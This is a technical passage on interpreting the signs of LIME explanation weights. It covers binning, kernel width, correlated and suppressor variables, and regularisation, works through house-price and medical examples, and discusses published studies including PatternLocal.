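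The first chart compares 11 a.m. with midnight, and the second compares it with the average hour, about 11:30. Both comparisons are valid, but they would lead a reader to opposite conclusions about whether the time of day mattered. The sign of a contribution also matters little when the value is close to the mean. At noon, the hour's effect in the second chart would have the opposite sign and still be negligible.

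The R version of LIME went part of the way in November 2018. According to the change log that tidymodels publishes, version 0.4.1 began to multiply the weight by the variable's value when it plots a regression explanation with unbinned variables. The plotting code of lime shows how limited this change is:

- It applies only to models that predict a quantity. For a classifier, the chart still colours the bare weight and labels it "Supports" or "Contradicts". For the 35-year-old patient in the heart-disease example, a positive slope for age would appear as support for heart disease.
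- The code multiplies by the value in the data and doesn't subtract a mean. For areas, ages and other variables that are never negative, the product always has the sign of the weight. The small house would get a bar of +140 for its area in place of +2, in the same colour as before.
- The axis still has the label "Weight".

If the user standardises the data first, the same code gives −60 for area and +45 for age, which are the contributions against the mean. Normalising beforehand can therefore reverse the colour of a bar in R, while it has almost no effect on the chart in the Python package. The R package also has a heatmap that summarises many explanations and colours the weights without multiplying them. With standardised data, the area of the small house would be red for negative in the bar chart and blue for positive in the heatmap. The change log lists no later revision of this up to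 the latest release, in December 2025.

Another R package, iml, has used effects from the start. Its documentation explains that plotting the coefficients of numerical variables "makes no sense", because a negative coefficient can still raise the prediction when the value is also negative. That is correct, but with unstandardised data the problem is more often a positive value below the mean, which multiplying by the raw value doesn't reveal.

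### When the intercept is high

If the intercept is higher than the surrogate's prediction, the contributions must have a negative sum, however ordinary the case is.

This happened in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, 2018), which defines a variable's local contribution as its coefficient multiplied by its value. Hall simulated data in which four variables determine the outcome and eight are noise, trained a gradient boosting machine (a model that adds up many small decision trees), and used LIME to explain a low, a median and a high prediction. The last column below is the surrogate's prediction minus its intercept.

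| Case | Model's prediction | Surrogate's prediction | Intercept | Sum of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.70 | −0.23 |
| 90th percentile | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.76 | +0.10 |

Every contribution was negative for the median case, although one would expect some variables to push the prediction up and others to push it down. Hall attributes this to the intercept of 0.70, which is more than twice the model's prediction, and doesn't find it alarming, because the contributions are offsets from that intercept. Only their sum has to be negative, but with such a large gap it isn't surprising that all of them were.

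The contributions are negative relative to a prediction of 0.70, which was not typical in these data. If the reference had been a case for which the surrogate predicts less than 0.47, at least one contribution would have been positive. Hall's surrogate also fitted poorly. Its prediction for the median case was 0.17 too high, and it explained only 57% of the variation in the model's output nearby, so some of the negative signs may come from the poor fit rather than from the model. Hall recommends checking the intercept of every LIME explanation, because the generated cases can include many that would never occur in real data, which can make the intercept unrealistic.

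## Why the sign means something else when LIME sorts values into bins

With binning off, LIME gives the 35-year-old heart-disease patient a positive weight for age, although being 35 lowers her predicted risk compared with the average patient. With binning on, which is the default, the weight is negative for the same model and patient. If the patients' ages follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a quarter of them are younger than about 43. The surrogate's age input is then 1 for generated patients under 43 and 0 for the rest, so the weight estimates the difference in predicted risk between patients in her age range and those outside it. At 0.4 percentage points of risk per year, that difference is about −7 points, close to the −6 points that her age contributes relative to the mean.

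A binned weight is therefore a kind of contribution, measured against the average of the generated cases outside the explained case's range. A reader can interpret its sign without knowing whether the value lies above or below the mean.

### The comparison behind a binned weight

LIME draws the value of each column independently of the others. If the kernel is very wide, all generated cases have equal influence, and least squares gives each column

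weight = average output inside the bin − average output outside it.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives an equivalent formula for p equally full bins, in which the weight is p/(p − 1) times the difference between the average output inside the bin and the overall average. With quartiles, the factor is 4/3. It is larger than 1 because the weight compares the average inside the bin with the average outside it, whereas the overall average includes the bin.

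In one example, a model's output rises by 1 for each standard deviation increase in a normally distributed variable. The boundaries between the variable's quartiles are at standardised values of −0.674, 0 and 0.674.

| Quartile of the explained case | Average z inside | Average z outside | Binned weight | Continuous weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −1.27 | +0.42 | −1.69 | +1 |
| Second | −0.32 | +0.11 | −0.43 | +1 |
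| Third | +0.32 | −0.11 | +0.43 | +1 |
| Highest | +1.27 | −0.42 | +1.69 | +1 |

The slope is the same in every row, yet the binned weight is negative for half of all cases. (The package's own values differ slightly, because it generates numbers inside each bin from that bin's mean and standard deviation.)

If areas and ages are normally distributed, a quarter of the houses are smaller than 79.8 square metres and a quarter are less than 26.5 years old. The small, new house is in the lowest quartile for both, so its area gets a weight of 60 × (−1.69) = −102 and its age gets −30 × (−1.69) = +51.

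| | Area (70 m²) | Age (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous weight | +60 | −30 |
| Contribution against the mean | −60 | +45 |
| Binned weight, quartiles | −102 | +51 |
| Binned weight, deciles | −70 | +59 |

Both binned weights have the opposite sign to the continuous ones and the same sign as the contributions, so a reader can correctly conclude from the binned chart that the small area lowered the price and the low age raised it.

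The sizes of the weights are less reliable, because every house in a bin gets the same weight. Area contributes −42 for a house of 79 square metres and −120 for one of 40, but both get a weight of −102. The weights also depend on how the bins are chosen. With deciles, which the package offers as an alternative, the weight for area falls from 2 times to 1.2 times the weight for age.

The surrogate's prediction has the same limitation. Its intercept is 453, the average price of houses outside both bins, and adding the two weights gives 402. That is the average price of small, new houses, but the model predicts 425 for this one. A 25-year-old house of 45 square metres would have the same explanation, although the model predicts 352.5 for it.

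### Reading the sign in each mode

ADS's *Enhanced LIME*, a documentation page for Oracle's data-science library, describes both modes and gives each its own reading. When the surrogate uses the normalised numbers directly, a positive coefficient means that the output rises as the variable's value rises. When it uses bins, a positive coefficient means that having a value in this range increased the prediction. Applied to the area of the house, these rules give:

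| | Binning off | Binning on |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | +60 | −102 |
| Label in LIME's chart | the variable's name | the variable's name and the range, such as "area <= 79.77" |
| Correct reading | a larger area would raise the price | an area in this range lowers the price, compared with areas outside it |

The label is a quick way to tell which mode produced a chart. Oracle's version also shows whether it binned the continuous variables and has a legend explaining how to read the bars.

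Elsewhere, the same page states that, on centred and scaled data, the sign and magnitude of a linear model's coefficients indicate each variable's contribution. This is inconsistent with the page's rule for unbinned variables, under which the coefficients indicate slopes. For the small house, the slope and the contribution have opposite signs.

ADS also warns that a binned coefficient doesn't show what happens when the variable moves into a different range. For a house of 110 square metres, in the third quartile, the weight for area is +26. Adding 20 square metres would raise the price by 40 and removing 20 would lower it by 40, and both changes would take the house out of that quartile. The surrogate can't distinguish them because it receives a 0 in both cases.

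*Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) treats this loss of information as a serious flaw in combining binned inputs with a linear surrogate. Its example has four bins in a row, with the explained case in the second. The first bin belongs to one class and the last two to another, but the surrogate merges all three into "outside". The paper shows that the number of generated cases from each region affects the weight, while the boundaries between the other bins do not. It recommends choosing bins based on the model's predictions rather than the data's distribution. It tested this on four data sets, using the true outcomes in place of a model's predictions. Bins from decision trees separated the outcomes better than quartiles did, with fewer distinct regions.

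Terms vary between papers, which can be confusing. *LIMEtree* (2020), which replaces the linear surrogate with a decision tree, also warns that turning off binning changes what the explanation means. But it calls the binned version sensitivity analysis, a term other authors use for slopes.

### Garreau and von Luxburg's formula

The quartile calculation above assumes a very wide kernel. Garreau and von Luxburg derived the weight for any kernel width, for a linear model and a large number of generated cases. In their version of LIME, the influence of a case depends on the distance between the actual numbers, as exp(−d² / 2ν²), where ν is the kernel width. For one column, the weight is

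w = −b · θ / (α(1 − α)).

Here b is the model's slope. The other two symbols describe where the bin lies in the neighbourhood. Let x be the explained case's value, and let the generated values come from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Giving nearby cases more influence turns this into another normal distribution, which is narrower and closer to x. Its mean and variance are

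m̃ = (ν²m + s²x) / (ν² + s²) and s̃² = ν²s² / (ν² + s²).

(The paper prints the second expression as s̃ without the square, but its proofs use it as the variance.) If the bin runs from q₋ to q₊, and h is the density of this weighted distribution, then:

- α is the share of the weighted distribution that lies inside the bin.
- θ = s̃² · (h(q₊) − h(q₋)), which compares the density at the bin's upper edge with the density at its lower edge.

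The factor −θ / (α(1 − α)) equals the weighted average of the variable inside the bin minus its weighted average outside. So the theorem describes the same comparison as before, except that cases near x count more. As the kernel becomes very wide, m̃ approaches m, α approaches 1/4, and the formula gives the four quartile weights in the table.

Since α lies between 0 and 1, the denominator is positive, and the sign depends on b and θ. A normal density is higher at the edge closer to its mean. If the middle of the bin lies above m̃, the lower edge is closer, so θ is negative and the weight has the same sign as the slope; if it lies below m̃, the weight has the opposite sign. The lowest and highest quartiles extend to infinity, so the signs of their weights never change with the kernel width.

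Garreau and von Luxburg describe it as good news that the weights are proportional to the model's slopes. Because of this, a variable the model ignores gets a weight of zero, apart from random variation. But a weight can still have the opposite sign to the slope, because the factor between them differs from column to column and can be negative.

### How a weight can vanish or flip

The factor can also be zero. This happens when the middle of the bin coincides with m̃, at a kernel width of

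ν² = s² · (2x − q₋ − q₊) / (q₋ + q₊ − 2m),

provided that the right-hand side is positive. Take a variable with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and slope +1, and a case with the value 0.6, in the bin from 0 to 0.674. The formula gives ν² = (1.2 − 0.674) / 0.674 = 0.78, so the weight vanishes at a width of about 0.88.

| Kernel width | m̃ | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | −0.25 |
| 0.88 | 0.34 | 0 |
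| 1 | 0.30 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 0.06 | +0.36 |
| Very large | 0 | +0.43 |

At a width of 0.5, the negative weight is misleading whether it is read as the slope, which is +1, or as the contribution against the mean, which is +0.6. The value lies near the upper edge of its bin, so cases just above the bin have a lot of influence, and their outputs are higher than those of cases inside it. At this width, the sign depends mostly on which half of the bin the value is in.

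Garreau and von Luxburg showed the effect with the model f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ on data with ten columns. They generated 10,000 cases per explanation and repeated the experiment 20 times. At a kernel width of 1, the first two weights were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model's two slopes are equal in size, and the other eight weights were close to zero. At a width of 0.53, the second weight disappeared but the first did not. Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that users should not attach too much importance to the size of the weights.

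### What changes with the package's own kernel

When binning is on, the Python package's distance depends only on how many columns have different bins. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* analyses this default and proves that, for a linear model, the LIME weight doesn't depend on the kernel width.

This kernel gives every part of a bin equal influence. It can give more influence to cases that share the explained case's bin, but the averages inside and outside that bin stay the same. Every value between 0 and 0.674, including 0.6, therefore gets a weight of about +0.43 at any practical width. The flip at 0.88 comes from the distance that Garreau and von Luxburg chose for their first analysis, and users of the package's default kernel won't encounter it with a linear model.

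However, a weight can vanish or change sign in other ways, most simply when a value crosses a bin boundary. A house of 99 square metres gets a weight of −26 for its area and one of 101 square metres gets +26, although the model's prices for them differ by only 4 thousand euros. The sign change is correct, since one house is below average and the other above, but the weights exaggerate the difference.

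A weight can also be zero, however steep the slope, when the bin is centred on the mean. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives the example of using five bins instead of four, where the middle bin has the same average as the cases outside it.

Quartiles can have the same problem if the data are skewed. Waiting times often follow an exponential distribution, with many short waits and a few very long ones. If the mean is 10 minutes, the third quartile runs from 6.9 to 13.9 minutes, and its average is exactly 10 minutes. In a linear model, waiting time would get a weight of about zero for any case in this quartile. For a wait of 13 minutes, this hides a contribution of three times the slope per minute.

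For nonlinear models, the kernel width matters again and can change the sign, as *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* also shows. An interaction between two variables is enough. Suppose that being in the smallest quartile adds 10 thousand euros to the price of a house in the newest quartile, but takes 10 thousand off the price of any older house. For a small, new house, the effect of its size is +10. The surrogate has only one weight for size, so it has to average over new and older houses:

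weight = 10 × (influence share of new houses) − 10 × (influence share of older houses).

A quarter of the generated houses are new. With two columns, the default kernel width of 1.06 raises their share of the influence to 34%, and the weight is −3.2. Only a width below about 0.67 would give the new houses more than half of the influence and make the weight positive. With ten columns, the default width is larger and their share is 27%. The binned weight is then a comparison of averages over almost the whole data set, and its sign can be wrong for the case LIME is explaining.

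### Two studies of altered inputs

Binning data before they reach the model is a different operation from LIME's own binning and has different effects. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel kept the forest fixed but replaced each age with the midpoint of its range before the forest received it, using 3, 5 or 10 ranges that were either equally wide or contained equal numbers of people.

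Patel used both SHAP and LIME to explain the same 120 predictions under each of these six conditions and with the original ages. Both methods involve random draws, so Patel also measured how much repeating an explanation with new draws changes the number for age. The table shows the typical change due to binning as a multiple of this random variation.

| Ranges for age | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
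| 3, equally wide | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5, equally wide | 9.1 | 0.59 |
| 10, equally wide | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equally full | 17 | 1.15 |
| 5, equally full | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10, equally full | 2.4 | 0.10 |

The change exceeded the random variation in all six conditions for SHAP, but in only two for LIME. Where the value is below 1, a user who ran LIME once with each version of the data couldn't distinguish the effect of binning from chance. That doesn't mean binning had no effect, because Patel compared the binned and original ages using the same random draws.

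LIME's own binning was turned off in these runs, since otherwise LIME would have binned age even in the comparison with the original data. Its weights were therefore slopes per standard deviation. Patel suggests that a straight line fitted across several ranges averages out the steps between them. SHAP's contributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so they change when the prediction does. LIME's larger random variation may also hide a real effect. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

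The study covers one variable in one data set and doesn't count sign changes, but it is a useful contrast to the house example, in which binning the surrogate's inputs reversed both signs without changing the model or its predictions. Patel also ran LIME with its own binning on and found that the surrogate typically explained 62% of the variation in the forest's output, compared with 54.5% with binning off. Binning improved the fit somewhat here, but both surrogates left much of the variation unexplained.

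In an earlier experiment, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020, *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*) checked LIME's signs against the rules of a small decision tree, which are easy to read. They trained the tree to recognise which of 12 copyists had written a passage of a twelfth-century Bible, from ten normalised measurements of the writing. They then explained one prediction with LIME in three ways, using the original measurements, a version with three randomly chosen measurements set to −10, and a binned version.

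With the original measurements, the signs agreed with the rules. For example, the tree requires the distance between columns to exceed −0.10, and LIME counted this passage's value of 0.20 as positive evidence. Because that value is above the mean, a positive slope gives a positive contribution, so we can't tell from this example which of the two the sign represents. A better test would be a measurement that the tree requires to be low and that is low in this passage, because the slope would be negative and the contribution positive.

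The signs were wrong in the version with the random changes, which had replaced the distance between columns with −10. The binned version agreed with the rules better, so the experiment is evidence that corrupted inputs can disturb the signs, not that binning does. The surrogate's reported fit did not reveal the problem, because the explanation with the worst signs had the highest R², the share of variation that the surrogate explained. R² was 0.39 for the corrupted measurements, 0.13 for the original ones and 0.09 for the bins.

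## What correlated variables do to the sign

Larger houses usually have more rooms. LIME's generated cases don't follow this pattern because the package draws each column separately. A generated house may have eight rooms and the area of a studio flat. A weight therefore describes what the model does when one variable changes and the others stay the same. Among real cases the variables change together, so the prediction may move in the opposite direction from the one the weight's sign indicates.

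### Three questions about the same variable

Someone who asks whether more rooms raise the price of a house may mean any of these:

- How does the prediction change if only the number of rooms changes?
- How do predictions differ between real houses with many rooms and real houses with few?
- How does the number of rooms relate to the prices that buyers actually pay?

Suppose a model predicts the price, in units of 10 thousand euros above or below the average, as

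f = 3·z₁ − z₂,

where z₁ is the standardised area and z₂ the standardised number of rooms. The negative slope is plausible, because more rooms in the same area means smaller rooms. Among the real houses, the two variables have a correlation of 0.8.

With binning off, LIME reports weights of +3 for area and −1 for rooms. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, prove more generally that if the model is linear and LIME draws each column independently around the explained case, the weights converge to the model's slopes as the number of generated cases grows.

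Among real houses, the correlation is 0.8, so a house with one standard deviation more rooms is on average 0.8 standard deviations larger. Its predicted price therefore differs by 3 × 0.8 − 1 = +1.4. This is the right number for someone comparing the predictions for houses on the market, while −1 is right for an owner who wants to put up a partition wall, which adds a room but no floor area.

Neither number is enough to work out how actual prices change with the number of rooms, because that also depends on the model's errors. If the errors are unrelated to the number of rooms, actual prices also rise by 1.4 per standard deviation. If the model overestimates the prices of houses with many rooms, and the overestimate grows by 2 per standard deviation, actual prices fall by 0.6 per standard deviation.

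The discrepancy remains when the slope is turned into a contribution, and also after binning. For a house with z₂ = 1, rooms contribute −1 relative to the mean, although real houses with that many rooms have an average prediction 1.4 above the mean. With binning, a house in the highest quartile for rooms gets a weight of about −1.7, although predictions for real houses in that quartile average 2.4 higher than for the rest.

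Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, read a LIME weight as the change in the outcome when one variable increases by one unit and the others stay unchanged. Statisticians read the coefficients of an ordinary linear model the same way. But Salih and colleagues consider this reading unrealistic when groups of variables change together, and they worry that users will give the weights more meaning than ordinary coefficients because LIME produced them.

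Other methods measure how predictions vary among real cases. In *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose scoring each variable from 0 to 1 over a whole data set. They centre the variable and the model's outputs, multiply the two for each case, and compare the sum of these products with the sum of their absolute values. A score above 0.5 means that the variable and the output mostly move in the same direction. If the houses follow a normal distribution, the number of rooms scores about 0.90, even though its LIME weight is negative for every house.

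### How +1.4 can appear in a LIME explanation

The number +1.4 can also come out of a LIME-style regression, but only if the neighbourhood keeps the correlation and the surrogate leaves out area:

| Weight for rooms | Area is in the surrogate | Area is not in the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Columns drawn independently | −1 | −1 |
| Correlation of 0.8 preserved | −1 | +1.4 |

When the surrogate includes both variables, least squares can separate their effects even if they are correlated. Without area, the surrogate can reproduce the higher prices of large houses only by raising the weight for rooms, from −1 to −1 + 3 × 0.8 = 1.4. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. If rooms and area are independent, the number of rooms carries no information about area, so the weight stays at −1.

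(The table gives all cases equal influence. With the package's default kernel for two columns, +1.4 becomes +0.8, because the correlation is weaker among the cases with the most influence.)

LIME lists at most ten variables by default, so it often leaves some out. The omission does little harm when the model is linear, because the package draws its columns independently. It can cause problems if a user replaces the generated cases with real rows to make the neighbourhood more realistic. The weight for rooms could then be positive in a short explanation and negative in a longer one that also includes area.

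### How ridge and lasso share out the credit

A penalty on the weights can have a similar effect even when both variables are in the surrogate. Suppose again that the neighbourhood keeps the correlation of 0.8. Ridge regression minimises the mean squared error plus λ(w₁² + w₂²), which gives

w₁ + w₂ = 2 × 1.8 / (1.8 + λ)

w₁ − w₂ = 4 × 0.2 / (0.2 + λ).

The 2 and the 4 are the sum and the difference of the model's slopes, +3 and −1. The 1.8 and the 0.2 are 1 plus the correlation and 1 minus the correlation. The two variables usually rise and fall together, so the data contain little information about the difference between their slopes, and even a small penalty shrinks that difference a lot. Ridge therefore pulls the weights of positively correlated variables towards each other.

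The lasso minimises half the mean squared error plus λ(|w₁| + |w₂|). It tends to drop one of the variables:

| Penalty λ | Ridge: area | Ridge: rooms | Lasso: area | Lasso: rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | −1.00 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.28 | −0.39 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.90 | −0.10 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | +0.21 | 1.7 | 0 |

With ridge, the weight for rooms becomes positive once λ exceeds about 0.26, although the model's slope for rooms is −1. With the lasso, the weight for rooms is zero for any λ between 0.2 and 2.2, and the weight for area includes part of the effect of rooms. If two columns are identical, ridge splits the weight equally between them. The lasso fits equally well however it splits the weight, so which column it keeps can depend on their order.

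These effects are negligible in the Python package because the generated columns are almost uncorrelated and the ridge penalty is very weak. But the developer trains the black-box model on real, correlated data. If the developer uses ridge regression with a large penalty, the model itself may have a slope of +0.2 for rooms. LIME then correctly reports +0.2, but a reader can't tell from this number how another, equally sensible model would have divided the effect among the correlated variables.

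### Combinations that never occur

Because LIME draws each column independently, it also runs the model on cases unlike any in the model's training data. If area and rooms are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, fewer than one in 10,000 real houses are at least one standard deviation above average in area and at least one below average in rooms. Among independently drawn cases, the share is 2.5%, or about 126 of 5,000.

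Generating cases without regard to the correlation does no harm for a linear model, because its slopes are the same everywhere. Other models may behave arbitrarily where they had no training data. For example, suppose two variables, z₁ and z₂, have a correlation of 0.98, and a model outputs z₂ when they differ by less than 1, and −3·z₂ otherwise. Virtually all real cases fall under the first rule, where the model's slope for z₂ is +1, but many generated cases fall under the second. For a case at the mean of both variables, LIME with binning off and the default kernel width gives z₂ a weight of about −1.3. The model's slope has the opposite sign for practically every prediction it will make in use.

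A developer could exploit this by making a biased model behave harmlessly on unrealistic combinations of variables, so that LIME would mostly see harmless behaviour in the cases it generates. Salih and colleagues warn that both LIME and SHAP can produce explanations of biased classifiers that don't reflect the bias.

The same problem is simplest when two variables are exact copies. If z₁ and z₂ are equal in every real case, then 3·z₁ − z₂, 2·z₁ and z₁ + z₂ all give the same predictions for real cases. LIME gives z₂ a weight of −1 for the first formula, 0 for the second and +1 for the third. Each weight is correct for its model, but we can't use real cases to tell which formula is right.

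### Suppressor variables

Predicting an outcome can also require a variable that is unrelated to it. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example with two measurements. The first, x₁ = s + d, is the signal s that the model has to predict plus noise d. The second, x₂ = d, is only the noise. The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly.

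The second measurement is a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the outcome, but the model uses it to cancel the noise in the first measurement. If the signal and the noise have equal variance, the best prediction from x₁ alone explains half of the variance in s, and adding x₂ explains the rest.

The model's slope for x₂ is −1, and LIME reports this correctly. But among real cases, neither the predictions nor the true signal have any relation to x₂:

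| | Rooms in the house example | The suppressor x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the prediction when only this variable rises by 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Difference in predictions between real cases | +1.4 | 0 |
| Difference in actual outcomes, if the model is accurate | +1.4 | 0 |

Suppose s is 1 and d is 2 for one patient, so the measurements x₁ and x₂ are 3 and 2 and the prediction is 1. Relative to averages of zero, x₂ contributes −2. A high x₂ indicates only that the first measurement was noisy, but a doctor might take it as a good sign for this patient. In the paper's medical example, a model predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to remove noise. An explanation that highlights both regions may lead a doctor to look for disease in the healthy one.

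### A correction based on real cases

For linear models, Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014 correcting the weights by multiplying them by the covariances of the inputs. With a noise variance of 1, the corrected number for x₂ is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, where the first term comes from its covariance with x₁ and the second from its own variance. The same calculation for rooms gives 0.8 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = +1.4. The corrected number measures how the variable and the prediction move together among real cases, rather than the effect of changing that variable alone.

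Gjølbye and colleagues extend this to nonlinear models with a method called PatternLocal. It starts from the surrogate that LIME or a similar method has fitted around the explained case. It then applies the surrogate to real training cases, gives those near the explained case more influence, and computes for each variable

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ),

where ỹ is the surrogate's output and λ a penalty that stabilises the result when few training cases are nearby. The covariance decides the sign. Gjølbye and colleagues use the surrogate's output instead of the true outcome because they want to explain the model and not the task.

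They also give a proof that PatternLocal assigns exactly zero to the suppressor in a small nonlinear example, whatever the kernel width. The proof assumes that the kernel leaves the covariances unchanged, which is true only if the kernel is very wide. In the two-measurement example, with equal variances for signal and noise and a kernel exp(−d² / 2ν²), where d is now the distance and ν is the width, the corrected number for x₂ is −1/(1 + ν²) times that for x₁. At a width of 3 this ratio is −0.1, so the correction works well. At a width of 1 it is −0.5, and as the width approaches zero it approaches LIME's −1. A user therefore has to choose between a local explanation and one without the suppressor.

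### PatternLocal's results against LIME

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on two sets of artificial images for which they knew the relevant pixels. The first, XAI-TRIS, has 40,000 images per scenario, showing simple block shapes on a noisy background. The noise is independent from pixel to pixel in some scenarios and smooth in others, which lets background pixels act as suppressors. The classifiers reached at least 90% accuracy.

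PatternLocal clearly outperformed LIME and the other explanation methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, or when the shapes appeared in random positions and orientations. But with random positions and smooth noise, two simple edge-detection filters did as well or better. In another experiment, PatternLocal's performance stayed stable as Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced independent noise with smooth noise, while the other methods got worse, as one would expect if PatternLocal removes suppressors. It must have another advantage too, because it also produced better images than LIME when the noise was independent and there were no suppressors to remove.

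The second benchmark has 7,500 brain scans with artificial lesions. A neural network classified the scans by the shape of the lesions, and LIME and PatternLocal worked on patches of similar pixels. The table shows two errors, and lower is better for both. The distance error measures how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, and the misplaced share is the proportion of importance outside the lesions.

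| | PatternLocal | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Distance error, all patches | 0.166 | 0.171 |
| Misplaced share, all patches | 0.969 | 0.971 |
| Distance error, importance above 0.9 only | 0.102 | 0.196 |
| Misplaced share, importance above 0.9 only | 0.827 | 0.976 |

Over all patches, the two methods performed almost equally, and both did worse than integrated gradients, which had a distance error of 0.101. PatternLocal clearly outperformed LIME only among the patches with the highest importance, of which it selected an average of 2.5 per scan, compared with 4.5 for LIME. Even then, 83% of the importance it assigned was outside the lesions. The paper's conclusion that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods" on both benchmarks is too strong for these results.

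PatternLocal also had an advantage in the comparison because it had four settings to adjust and LIME had one. Gjølbye and colleagues chose each method's settings by comparing its explanations with the known answers on a separate set of images. Someone explaining a real model doesn't have those answers, so they can't choose the settings this way.

The PatternLocal paper lists further limits. The method needs representative training data near the explained case, and private data may be impossible to share. It also assumes that the same input means the same thing in every case, which holds for brain scans in a standard position but not for ordinary photographs, where an object can be anywhere.

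There is even less evidence that PatternLocal gets the direction of a variable's effect right. Both error measures use the absolute size of the importance, so they don't test the sign, and neither benchmark uses tabular data. The formula implies that PatternLocal would give rooms a positive sign in the house example, at least with a wide kernel. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the reader wants to compare different houses or predict the effect of adding a room to one house by putting up a wall.

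### Explanations as evidence about the world

Many researchers use LIME and SHAP to learn about the data and not just about a model. Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantial use of these methods; 94% used SHAP and 13% used LIME. Researchers interpreted the direction of a variable's effect in three quarters of the papers. In 42.5%, they treated explanations as evidence of how variables relate to real outcomes, for example by recommending measures to reduce customer churn. They did so in 16% of the 56 papers from leading journals.

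Wang and colleagues tested how often such conclusions would be right by generating 81 data sets of 5,000 cases from formulas with known effects. They varied the number of variables (10, 20 or 30), the numbers of squared terms and interactions (0, 5 or 10 of each), and the correlation between one pair of variables (0, 0.5 or 1). For each data set they trained several kinds of model, kept the most accurate, and explained 100 of its predictions.

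Wang and colleagues test direction by changing one variable by a small amount and leaving the others as they are. LIME passes if the sign of its weight matches the direction in which the true outcome moves. For SHAP, they check whether the variable's contribution rises or falls, not whether it is positive or negative, so both tests concern slopes. Guessing would score 0.5.

LIME's average score was at least 0.9, except when Wang and colleagues used only the largest changes, and SHAP's average was higher. But on the worst data sets, LIME's score fell to about 0.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that a good average gives little reassurance to a researcher who has one data set and can't tell whether LIME does badly on it.

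They don't say whether they turned off LIME's binning. The high average suggests that they did, because binned weights have the opposite sign to the slope in about half of cases.

Correlation harmed the results more than any other property they varied. Some of this harm was unavoidable given their design, because in 27 of the 81 data sets the correlation is 1, which makes one variable an exact copy of another. Those data contain no information about the two variables' separate effects, so no explanation method could recover them. But each data set has at most one correlated pair, whereas many variables are related in real business data, so the average of 0.9 may be too optimistic for practice.

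Even a correct result in this test can mislead. Wang and colleagues also simulated users who decide whether to download an app. In their formula, the standardised slope is +1.2 for technological skill and −2.0 for concern about privacy, and the two variables have a correlation of about 0.63. By the same calculation as for rooms, an increase of one standard deviation in skill goes with a change of 1.2 − 2.0 × 0.63 = −0.06 in the score that determines downloads. A positive LIME weight for skill would match the sign of its slope in the formula, but a marketing team that used it to target skilled users would gain nothing.

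### Equally accurate models with different signs

An accurate model doesn't guarantee a correct explanation, because different models can make equally good predictions from different variables. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. Wang and colleagues took the ten best models for each data set, whose accuracies were within three percentage points of each other, and used SHAP to rank each model's variables. In one data set, the same variable ranked first of 20 for one model and eleventh for another.

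They suggest treating such disagreement as a warning. For LIME, agreement between the models' explanations correlated at 0.70 with how well the order of importance matched the truth, but only at 0.22 with getting the direction right. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a sign is correct.

Salih and colleagues found that the sign of a variable's LIME weight can differ between models trained on the same medical data. They trained four kinds of model on 1,500 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, to recognise people who had had a heart attack. The models had similar accuracy. For the same participant, LIME treated alcohol consumption as evidence of a heart attack in two models and as evidence against it in the other two. It treated body mass index as evidence of a heart attack in one model and as evidence against it in three.

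Most of the ten variables were correlated, which makes it easier for their contributions to differ between models. But correlation may not be the only reason the signs differed. Salih and colleagues show results for one participant, for whom the models also gave different probabilities, and they don't report whether repeated runs of LIME gave the same signs.

### The reply that LIME describes the model

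Defenders of LIME can answer that it was designed to help people judge whether a model's predictions rest on good grounds, not to describe the world. For that purpose, a weight of −1 for a suppressor is useful. If the sensor that measures x₂ reads 5 too high, the prediction will be 5 too low. PatternLocal's ideal weight of zero would hide the model's dependence on that sensor.

Wang and colleagues largely accept this. They blame the data, not the explanation method, when equally accurate models lead to different explanations, because the data don't contain enough information to identify the true effects. They criticise researchers who treat an explanation as proof. They recommend using LIME and SHAP to find hypotheses, then testing these with methods designed for the purpose, such as regression, causal inference or experiments.

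The reply is less convincing for nonlinear models with strongly correlated inputs, because LIME's weight may mostly describe how the model responds to combinations of inputs it will never receive. The weight still describes the model's behaviour, but its sign can be wrong for someone who wants to know how the model treats real patients or houses.

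## When the fitted slope has the wrong sign for the model

Some of the wrong signs in the last section came from generated cases that combine values in ways no real case does. LIME's weight can also have the wrong sign when there is only one variable and every generated value is realistic. If the model's output is curved, the best straight line through a wide neighbourhood may rise even though the output falls at the explained case.

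### The weight as an average of slopes

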